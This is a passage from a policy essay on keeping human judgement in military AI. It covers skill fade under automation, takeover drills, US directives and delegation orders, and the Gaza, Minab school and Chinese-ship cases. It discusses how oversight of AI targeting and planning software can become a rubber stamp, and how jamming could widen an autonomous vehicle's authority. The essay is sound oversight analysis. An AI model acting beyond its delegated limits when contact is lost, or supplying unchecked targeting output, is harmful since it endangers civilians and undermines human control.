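The crews needed to know which of the system's outputs to believe, and when. On the Vincennes, the radar's altitude figures were far more reliable than the label "F-14", which was based on a single stray reply. The radar also tracked the Tornado accurately, but the software misidentified it. Radar measurements can be wrong too, and the track that led to the F/A-18's loss in 2003 was false. Hawley therefore argues that trust has to be specific to the situation and that crews have to build it through experience.

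### Bainbridge's ironies

Automation reduces that experience. "Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about people who supervise industrial processes, explains why this is hard to avoid. Its argument starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to automate them away, but can't work out how to automate everything and leaves the rest to the operator. Bainbridge calls this leftover work "an arbitrary collection of tasks" in a passage reproduced in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018).

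The work left to people usually includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires the manual skill to steady the process and the mental skill to work out what is wrong. Both fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have lost them. People usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine work did. The blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge's last irony, that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because people rarely have to step in.

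Suppose an officer used to divert 200 aircraft a year by hand and needs about 50 cases a year to stay competent. If software takes over 95% of the diversions, the officer handles ten, mostly difficult ones, and the force has to supply 40 practice cases. If better software takes over 99%, the officer handles two and needs 48 practice cases. Improving the software therefore increases the practice the force has to provide, even though it makes cutting the training budget look safer.

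The first officers to supervise planning software learned to plan without it, but their successors may not have. An early trial with experienced staff can therefore make human supervision look more effective than it will be ten years later.

### Evidence that skills fade

In a 2003 briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft "have atrophied". This was the Army's own diagnosis, not a measurement, and the Army attributed the loss to narrow training as much as to automation.

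Medicine has better data on how automation affects people's skills. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. It also did not test whether practice without AI would restore the doctors' performance. Spotting a growth on a screen is more like searching drone video for vehicles than choosing a plan, so the result is a stronger warning for image analysts than for commanders.

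For commanders, the argument is mostly theoretical. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) start from what the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp quickly what matters in a confused situation. They argue that commanders develop it through education, experience and repeated independent judgement, and that software which supplies the judgement removes the practice. This is plausible and fits Bainbridge's argument, but *coup d'œil* is hard to measure. A force could test part of the claim by giving one group of young officers the planning software from the start and another group only after a year of planning by hand, then setting both groups the same unfamiliar problems with and without the software.

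One reply is that new skills replace old ones. An officer who no longer has to copy coordinates between systems loses little, and can use the time to learn how the software fails and how to question it. Hawley gives some support to the idea that new skills are needed, citing research which found that computer-based work demands more intellectual skill, and an early Army assessment that the Command Post of the Future display needed soldiers with a wider "intellectual bandwidth". But Hawley concludes that these skills add to the training people need, as they did for Patriot crews, who had to understand both the air battle and the software.

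People can safely lose a skill if they don't need it to notice an error or to carry on when the software stops. An officer can forget how to calculate fuel consumption to the last kilogram, but should still see at once that an aircraft with 20 minutes of fuel cannot reach an airfield 30 minutes away.

### Practising the takeover

The simplest remedy is to practise without the system. Before the software arrives, a headquarters should record how quickly and how well its staff plan by hand, so that it has a baseline for later tests. It can then find out how often staff need to practise by testing some after one month without planning by hand, others after three and others after six. If scores drop sharply between one month and three, a yearly exercise is too infrequent.

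Such drills can themselves become routine. Army investigators criticised Patriot training before 2003 for "rote drills". Hawley reports that when the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, the unit completed its training events but did not reach its performance objectives, and crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft. Training records should therefore show what crews can do rather than which sessions they attended.

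The Defense Science Board recommended that scenarios be confusing and include "unbriefed surprises", and the Vincennes inquiry suggested flying target drones like airliners in live missile exercises. In a headquarters, trainers could plant errors in the software's output, such as a false track or a misread order. Specific training reduced over-reliance in Skitka's experiment but could also make people too suspicious, so trainers should mix two kinds of test. The first is a case like the Tornado, where the software presents a wrong answer as certain. The second is a case like the Vincennes, where the software is right but a trusted colleague contradicts it. Using both would expose crews that always defer to the software as well as crews that always overrule it.

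The number of tests matters too. A crew that catches all 20 planted errors could still miss up to 14% of such errors in the long run, at the 95% confidence level. The crew would have to catch about 60 in a row to lower that limit to 5%.

Experience helps, though it did not save Flight 655. The captain of the Vincennes had moved the ship's best air defence officer to an advisory seat, which left an inexperienced officer in the old post and removed a check on operators' reports. The experienced officer then passed on the false report. Hawley found that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key Patriot posts and, ten years later, that it still moved crews on before they were fully proficient. Longer postings would help, but they would do some harm to careers and other units.

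Crews also need time together. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", which means speaking up firmly when a superior is about to make a mistake. Trainers can test for forceful backup by giving one junior team member a fact that contradicts the plan, then timing how long that fact takes to reach the person who can stop the launch.

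A staged handover can reduce the shock of taking over. The software could first show what it is about to do and which inputs it is using, then hand over one task at a time while the crew catches up, rather than switching everything to manual at once. The order that led to the F/A-18's loss in 2003 shows that, at a minimum, everyone must know what the system will do next if they obey. Testers should measure the time from the alert to the crew's first correct decision. If that takes three minutes and the decision is due in one, a plan that relies on people taking over will fail, however well they perform afterwards.

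Crews need a fallback for when networks fail and need to know when to use it. The Gettysburg's data link was down for about three hours on the evening of the shootdown, and the Patriot battery that hit the Tornado had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend keeping a fallback that does not depend on digital systems. The criteria for firing should also change when information is missing. For example, a crew without a working friend-or-foe system should stop treating the lack of a reply as a sign of an enemy. An exercise can test both by cutting a link without warning, then recording how long the crew takes to notice and whether it becomes more cautious.

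Hawley doubts that any of this is enough. People are bad at watching a machine for hours and then acting within seconds, and Hawley calls it unreasonable, in many respects, to expect them to do so reliably. Taking control away from the machine is also risky. After the second shootdown in 2003, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, which often takes too long to get when a ballistic missile is incoming. No more missiles came, so the delay did no harm. Hawley still favours a high degree of automation against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm people trying to approve each shot. If crews keep failing takeover tests, a force should either give them more of the routine work to keep them in practice, or stop relying on them to take over and instead limit where and when the system may fire.

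## Deciding who may authorise what, and who answers for it

Somebody has to set the limits within which a system may act, and answer for what it does within those limits. Officials and diplomats wrote most of the rules on this with weapons in mind, so the rules give much less guidance to a commander who hands planning or target selection to software.

### What the law asks of someone who relies on software

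Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who "plan or decide upon" an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, points out that customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed, imposes similar duties.

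The officer who approves the strike on the four vehicles near the river crossing decides upon an attack and therefore has this duty to verify the target. The software's label, "rocket launcher", can help with verification only if the officer has reason to believe it, such as a record of how well the software has identified covered vehicles in similar weather. The law sets no percentage at which a target counts as verified. If a drone is available and nothing suggests that the vehicles are about to fire, a second look is feasible, so the officer has a duty to order one.

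The duty to cancel a strike lasts until impact, so somebody has to keep watching after approval and be able to call it off. An officer who has already opened the next case cannot do this.

Software also changes what is feasible. It can compare a building with recent satellite images and public websites in seconds, so a staff has less excuse for striking a clinic. But it also raises the pace, and a commander might argue that half-hour reviews are not feasible when 1,000 recommendations arrive in a day. That argument looks weak when the commander chose the pace and the number of reviewers, but it is much stronger for the crew of a ship under missile attack, who had no choice about either.

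### Rules for weapons, and software that is not one

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. Its current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapon designs that leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision had missed an opportunity to clarify it. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, US officials defended the word as flexible, arguing that no single level of judgement suits every situation. That is reasonable, as air defence shows, but a commander cannot use such a flexible standard to judge when a headquarters has fallen below it.

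The directive is more exact about how weapons must behave. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The exceptions are weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks.

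The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Suppose a program finds the four vehicles, labels them and proposes a missile, and an officer approves after a five-second glance. Formally, an operator has selected the target, so the missile is exempt from the senior review, and the program is not a weapon, so the directive does not cover it. If a timer replaced the officer, the program and missile together would select and engage a target without human intervention, and would normally need both rounds of approval. The directive therefore treats the two arrangements very differently because of a brief human approval whose quality it does not regulate.

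On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or left less room for human judgement. The update was due by 3 September, but as far as the public record shows, the Pentagon had not issued it by early December, so the 2023 text remains in place.

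The memorandum gives commanders little guidance on the use of force. Its accountability clause makes them answerable for preventing censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and breaches of Americans' civil liberties. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable a system the armed forces depend on. Suppliers' terms, such as Anthropic's refusal to allow certain uses of Claude, will therefore no longer do much to restrict military use, and the limits will have to come from the armed forces' own rules.

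Those forces are under orders to move fast. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January memorandum, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, set the aim of "becoming an ‘AI-first’ warfighting force across all components". According to a paper from Fudan University, the Defense Department has disclosed that over 1.3 million personnel used its GenAI.mil platform within five months and deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents. The department also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and robots, to start work by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

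Targeting doctrine may have changed too. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on SoftwareSeni's company blog, relays a Bloomberg report from June that the Pentagon approved new doctrine in April under which people monitor strikes that AI initiates and can veto them. This is weak evidence, because the account is second-hand and the doctrine has not been released. If the report is accurate, some commanders have gone from approving strikes beforehand to being able to veto them, without any public debate.

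The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the analyst Bryan Clark calls this a "big change". Hudson says the bill would cover systems that support or "materially" influence planning, the choice of targets and weapons, or recommendations to attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

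The House committee's approach seems more practical, because officials could apply it to a program that ranks targets without requiring a weapons review for every weather map. They would still have trouble deciding what is material, since software that leaves a convoy off its list influences the decision as much as software that recommends an escort.

A Senate committee's bill would require that people can supervise and stop a system, and that the system records the data and logic behind its choice of targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. These requirements are easier to check than "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the bill repeats without settling its meaning. However, the bill relies on a Pentagon office for testing, and the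 administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The bill's clearest rule bans using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

### What governments have agreed

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty states have endorsed, is broader than the directive because it covers decision support as well as weapons. Endorsing states agree to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to train staff to understand a system's limits and guard against automation bias, and to keep the ability to switch systems off. But the declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors.

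UN talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a single government can block agreement. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, note that the group of government experts has replaced the phrase "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. It is considering weapons that select and engage targets themselves, so even a binding text might not cover software that only recommends actions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that pressure for a binding text is growing among states and campaign groups.

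Allies use different terms for the human role they require. Britain asks for "context-appropriate human involvement", while the United States asks for appropriate judgement. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, argues that these terms rest on the same law. If so, a coalition staff would do better to agree on what its reviewers must check than on whether to call their role judgement, involvement or control.

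### How much control is enough

Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, makes the starkest case for speed, arguing that any armed force that insists on keeping people in the loop, or even on it, "will lose". The forecast concerns wars after 2030 and depends on AI that performs every cognitive task as well as people do. AI would then run at least the decisive early engagements by itself, and people would direct it mainly through the commander's intent. Lacey concludes that officers will need a deeper understanding of war than they have now, because they must do their thinking before the fighting starts.

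AI may well become that capable, but the argument holds only if speed also settles the outcome, which it seldom does outside missile defence, and if the intent is enough to guide the software. An intent to destroy the launchers that threaten a crossing can be clear and lawful, and the software may still attack timber lorries, because the intent gives a purpose but no information about what is under the tarpaulin. More capable software would make this mistake less often, but somebody would still have to judge beforehand how often is tolerable, and for which targets. The Patriot batteries of 2003 also worked to criteria that people had set in advance, and those criteria were far too broad for that war.

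Advocates of human control want someone to understand each use of force. Hudson argues that a person is not exercising independent judgement if they see only a final recommendation, cannot inspect the data behind it and have seconds to decide. According to Hepworth and colleagues, most definitions of meaningful human control require trained operators with good information, the means and time to intervene, a system that behaves predictably, and a framework of accountability that covers the system's whole life.

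Requiring an officer to understand each target before approving an attack on it is demanding but achievable for planned strikes, given enough reviewers. It is impossible against a salvo of missiles, and requiring it there will produce meaningless approvals. To understand a target, the officer needs to know why it is a military one, what evidence supports that, and who else the strike is likely to kill. The officer does not need a full explanation of how a large neural network arrived at a label, which nobody can give.

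Hepworth and colleagues think control is the wrong concept for capable machines, because it assumes close supervision over a link that the enemy will try to jam. They propose "meaningful human command", in which a machine acts on its own within the bounds of a commander's intent, as a subordinate does under mission command. Accountability then comes from the whole unit's controls and norms, including training, certification and orders, rather than from one person's ability to override the machine. The ethicist Kate Devitt had used the term in 2023 for a related idea, modelled on the directives patients write to govern their care when they can no longer speak.

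In a fictional illustration, a robot vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander chooses one of three routes and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed, to report at once if its exposure rises above normal, and to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. Dust slows the vehicle, adding 2–3%, so it carries on and informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but its message fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves once contact returns.

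Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working properly, and for a soldier who needs urgent surgery it probably is. But the 5% limit applied only while the radio worked. If an armed vehicle had the same kind of order, the enemy could widen the vehicle's authority by jamming its radio, and nobody could then correct it. Hepworth and colleagues also allow a machine to divide its task and delegate the parts to other machines, which raises the question of whether every limit on the first machine also applies to the others.

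The proposal is valuable because it includes the people who set the limits, tested the software and trained the crews, whom an approval button leaves out. But it cannot replace a judgement about each strike, because Article 57 applies to those who plan or decide upon a particular attack, however good the unit's norms are.

### Where software resembles a subordinate, and where it does not

Commanders have long delegated to people whose actions they could not see, and delegating to software is similar in many ways. A commander can give a lieutenant a purpose, some limits and a list of events to report, and can give software the same. Both can set out their plan before they start. Trust can also grow in a similar way. A new lieutenant gets small tasks first, and a force can let software reroute supply trucks for six months before letting it divert aircraft.

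A record of success, however, applies to only one version of the software. To be 95% confident that the software breaks its limits in fewer than 1% of cases, a force needs about 300 cases in a row without a breach. Unlike a lieutenant with the same record, who will be much the same next week, the software may behave differently after an update, so the force has to restart the count for whatever the update could have changed.

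The two also differ in how much they know without being told. A lieutenant who learned that a ceasefire envoy was on a flight would know to tell the commander, even if no order mentioned envoys. Hepworth and colleagues reproduce an assessment of which principles of mission command apply to machines. The answer is "No" for mutual trust, "Yes and No" for shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative, and "Yes" for accepting risk, on the grounds that machines can quantify risk and choose accordingly. The last answer seems wrong, or at least uses "accepting" in an odd sense. Software can calculate a risk, but accepting one includes answering for the result, which software can't do because it has nothing to lose.

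Copies of a program also make identical errors. Suppose ten units each meet the same new decoy, and each has a 10% chance of being fooled. If ten officers judge independently, the chance that at least half are fooled is about 0.16%. If ten copies of one program receive the same kind of image, either all are fooled or none are, so the chance is 10%, about sixty times higher. The average number of mistakes is one in both cases, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the difference. Officers from the same school share errors too, as the Patriot crews did, and a software fix can reach all ten units overnight. But an enemy who finds a decoy that fools one copy will know that it fools the others.

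Lorber (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI-First Doctrine and Its Implications for Modern Warfare*, describes the new American approach as making AI "a foundational component in the chain of command". This may be right about who does the work, but as an account of authority it conflicts with the White House's own memorandum, which defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals". Under that definition, a person must still hold a captain's place in the chain, even if software can do the captain's work.

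### Who takes the blame

When NOTUS asked about the directive, a Pentagon official replied that responsibility "rests with the human operator and the chain of command" and that the software bears none. The official also suggested that the directive always keeps a human operator in the loop, but its text does not require this. The official's point about responsibility is sound, but investigators will usually start with the operator rather than the chain of command, because the operator's name is in the log.

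The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little real control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators.

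The same thing could easily happen in a headquarters. The ten review teams described earlier had 14.4 minutes for a check that takes 30, so they skipped the report from a separate source. If one of them approved a strike on lorries, the log would show that an officer failed to verify the target, but not that the commander had accepted the pace with half the reviewers it needed, that a purchasing office had bought a screen that did not display sources, or that the supplier had overstated its test results.

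A fair inquiry would ask what each of these people could have known and changed. The officer answers for how they used the time and information available, and for saying so when these were not enough. The commander answers for the pace, the staffing and the limits.

Often none of them will be criminally liable. Ordering a strike in the honest but mistaken belief that the target is military is usually not a war crime. Commanders can be guilty over their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and did not try to prevent or punish them, but software does not commit crimes, so this doctrine hardly applies to its errors. The state may still owe reparation, and the force can discipline people for carelessness.

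Some philosophers argue that automation can leave a "responsibility gap", in which nobody answers for the result. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads to a system's deployment. This is true, but when thirty people in that chain have each done something slightly wrong, there can still be nobody who answers for the outcome. Moving accountability up to the level of the unit could make this worse. The remedy is to record who decided what before the fighting starts.

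### Writing the order

A delegation order states what the software may do without approval and who allowed it. The Cove offers five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine has not yet supplied them. The table shows what an order might contain for the damaged air base discussed earlier, where software diverts aircraft that are too short of fuel to wait for an officer's decision.

| Part of the order | Diverting aircraft that are short of fuel |
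|---|---|
| Task and purpose | Send each aircraft with 20 minutes of usable fuel or less to field A or B, so that every crew lands safely |
| Limits | These two fields only; no more than eight diversions; no route inside the enemy's missile range |
| Information needed | Fuel readings less than a minute old; the state of the runway, which the field has confirmed in the past ten minutes |
| Conditions for stopping | A crew refuses as unsafe, a field stops reporting, or the software assigns two aircraft to one space |
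| After a stop | Crews choose their own field; the duty officer takes the remaining cases |
| If headquarters is out of contact | Continue within the same limits, which do not widen |
| Approver | A named officer and a named deputy; nobody else may extend the limits |
| Expiry | When the runway reopens, at 06:00 or at any software update, whichever comes first |
| Record | Each diversion, the data behind it, and every refusal |

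Simply telling the software to stop would be dangerous here, because aircraft low on fuel can't wait while people sort out the problem. The order therefore has to include a safe state to fall back on. For a strike, that state is normally to hold fire, and the line about lost contact must also change so that the software does not attack if it cannot reach the approver. For the four vehicles, the commander might use an order like this one to delegate the search and the labelling, but not the decision to attack.

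The cap on the number of actions limits the damage from repeated errors. Suppose software reroutes 20 supply trucks an hour, and its map shows a bridge that has since collapsed. Under a twelve-hour order with no cap, it could send 240 trucks the wrong way if nobody noticed. If a person has to check the results after every 20 trucks, the damage stops at 20. An order should also state whether its limits accumulate. The robot vehicle in the story had already used 2–3% extra time when it reached the tree, and its order did not make clear whether the detour's 7% came on top of that.

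Hudson wants a rule, set from outside the unit, for when to stop using a system. If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, as after the strike on a girls' school in Minab, the system would be suspended from comparable missions until an independent review had examined the data and the approvals, and the public would get an explanation. The rule is based on the software industry's "error budget", under which a company that exceeds an agreed level of failure stops releasing new versions until it has fixed the cause.

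An enemy could fake such evidence to get a useful system suspended. Confining the suspension to comparable missions and holding a quick first review both limit that damage. A more serious obstacle is that a headquarters may no longer be able to plan by hand. Its commander would then have a strong reason to judge the evidence not credible, because suspending the software would leave the staff unable to plan.

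Naming an approver keeps responsibility from being spread across the staff, but a captain who had no say over the pace may then be blamed for failures they could not prevent. The order should therefore name both the officer who runs the system and whoever set the limits and the number of reviewers. Signing it then means accepting that the staff on duty can do the checks. The approver also needs the right to suspend the delegation without permission, and should have used it at least once in an exercise.

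No general can sign a separate order for each of several hundred thousand software agents. One standing rule for the whole force is enough for agents that draft routine reports. A brigade could issue a template for rerouting trucks and let its logistics officers fill in the dates. Any agent that selects targets or commits aircraft needs its own order from a commander who has the authority to make that decision, because nobody can delegate a power they do not hold.

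## Checking in operation whether anyone is still judging: Gaza, Iran and Somalia

An officer whose approval is required for each strike may still give it without exercising judgement. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether this is happening in a war, because armed forces keep their logs secret and most public evidence comes from unnamed staff, casualty monitors and leaks. There is still enough evidence to examine Israel's war in Gaza, the American war with Iran and the American campaign in Somalia. As far as anyone knows, a person formally made every decision to attack in all three.

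### Gaza: twenty seconds a name

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 described a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The officers said that the software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that at one time it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, because the armed groups have no women fighters. As Keating (2026) sums up the charge in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, staff served as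 a "rubber stamp".

Checking a target's sex removes very few errors. According to +972's sources, Lavender sometimes marked police officers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or used a militant's old phone. If 100 of the 1,000 names on a list are errors and ten of those names belong to women, the check removes ten errors and leaves 90.

The 10% error rate also applies only to the score threshold at which staff measured it. The officers said that the number of suspects kept changing as the army moved the threshold. Lowering it to get more targets adds people with lower scores, so a larger share of the new names will normally be wrong.

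The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine independently whether each target met the legal definitions. A database that ranks people by score could fit both sides' descriptions, so they disagree less about the software than they seem to. They contradict each other on how carefully people checked the targets, and outsiders cannot settle that without the logs.

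If the officer quoted by +972 is right, lack of time does not fully explain why each check took about 20 seconds. The officer handled dozens of names a day, and 60 names at that pace take 20 minutes. Other duties may have filled the rest of the shift, but it seems more likely that superiors expected no more than a glance.

Later reporting also puts more weight on rules that commanders set. The New York Times found in December 2024 that on the day of the Hamas attack, Israel's military leadership had authorised mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, far more than in earlier wars. The army acknowledged changing its rules but said it had followed the law. The Washington Post reported that month that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut the requirement to one when the war began.

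Such rules can matter more than the software's accuracy. Suppose 100 strikes on suspected militants in their homes each kill five bystanders, and the software has misidentified ten of the 100 targets. The strikes kill 510 civilians. Perfect identification would save the ten and the 50 people near them, but the other 450 would still die because a commander had accepted their deaths in advance. The software also adds to civilian deaths by supplying so many names. A rule that tolerates 20 civilian deaths per strike is much more dangerous with a list of 37,000 people than with one of 200.

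### Iran: an old entry in a database

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Maven from the start of the war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven finds potential targets partly by cross-referencing military databases, according to Defense One (2026). O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. Hudson, citing Reuters, writes that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes.

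*AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) puts the total after 11 days at 5,500, so the pace seems to have fallen by more than half after the first day, to about 400 a day. Reviewers were probably under the most strain on that first day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that AI had reduced work that took hours or days to seconds but that "the final decision is always made by a human". That may be true, but it would be just as true if the human only glanced at the case as if they spent half an hour reviewing it.

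The speed has not won the war. Nine months later, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven helped a staff hit more targets, but someone still had to judge whether hitting them would achieve anything.

On the first morning of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives the time as about 10:45, roughly an hour after the bombing began. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. The local prosecutor put the toll at 156. Early reports gave higher tolls, including at least 168 in *Deadly Iran school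 strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) and at least 175 in the Inquirer. The mission's count is probably the best available, because it came after months of investigation.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Livingstone cites satellite images, analysed by Amnesty International, showing that a wall separating the two was built sometime between 2013 and 2016. Just Security reports that a preliminary US inquiry found American forces likely responsible and traced the error to outdated intelligence. Cooper conceded in May that the strike "correlated" with a US missile.

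Press reports explain why the entry stayed wrong for so long. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times investigation that found an analyst had noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019. But the analyst used a tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders, though some people have described it as a warning they ignored. Staff also reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The database dates from the 1980s, still relies heavily on manual typing, and should have been replaced by an automated system years ago.

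The New York Times reported that the images of the site were seven years old. If one military site in 500 becomes civilian each year, about 14 sites on a list of 1,000 will have changed after seven years. An officer who sees the label "naval facility" without a date cannot know which 14 they are.

### Whether AI chose the school

Public accounts of AI's role conflict, and most rely on anonymous sources. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blame the analysts who built the target lists. They say the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound would have been on a list that people had compiled over decades. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role unclear but also says the school was on an AI-generated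 target list. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

The account given by Albergotti's sources fits the known failure better, because the wrong entry was years older than the war and could have been repeated without AI. That does not rule out a role for the software. Maven draws on military databases, so it can display an old mistake among hundreds of correct entries, at a pace that discourages anyone from checking further. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) likewise argues that it is too narrow to ask only whether an AI mistook the school for a military target.

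It would be more useful to know what the human reviewers did. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers would normally have checked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and could have asked for computer vision to compare old and new images if something seemed odd. It is not publicly known whether they asked. The Decoder adds that US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the underlying intelligence, and that it is unclear whether Central Command used it. Military Times reports that the question "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" had become central to the inquiries and that Washington had not answered it.

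Even with plenty of time, an officer could have thought hard about this target and still approved it, because the photograph was old and the database listed the site as military. Yet an internet search would have found the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. The people involved in Minab may have used their judgement but had the wrong information, whereas the officers in +972's account did not look at information they had.

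The UN mission was harsher, concluding that US forces had aimed at the school building itself and had not hit it by accident while attacking the base (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). This is compatible with the outdated entry, since a force can deliberately aim at a building it believes is a barracks. The mission found "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports its view that US forces had acted recklessly. The finding also covers a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) puts the combined toll of the two strikes at no fewer than 178 civilians.

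The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by late September, and Shalev writes that Washington did not answer three letters from the mission. However, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* summarises a September 2026 Bloomberg report that describes dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command also uses more public information in its targeting and has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

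These changes address the right failure, but Maven still cannot correct the official database, so the next system to read the same entry may repeat the error. Flags also create work, and reviewers may take the lack of a flag as reassurance. If the software flags 50 of 1,000 targets and each takes a team half an hour to check, the staff has to find 25 team-hours. If the flags include 12 of the 14 sites that have changed use, the other two are among the 950 targets that reviewers now have more reason to approve without a close look. Unflagged targets therefore need random checks too, like those proposed earlier for confident recommendations.

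### A ship that was not carrying nuclear parts

In spring 2026, during the same war, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report that had circulated across the US military described the ship as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo.

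Military planes were already in the air when officials found the mistake and called off the operation. One of CNN's four anonymous sources called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not say what the ship was actually carrying, and that Central Command did not immediately comment. Keating notes that nobody has explained publicly how officials found the error, so it is unclear whether a planned check caught it or somebody happened to look at the manifest.

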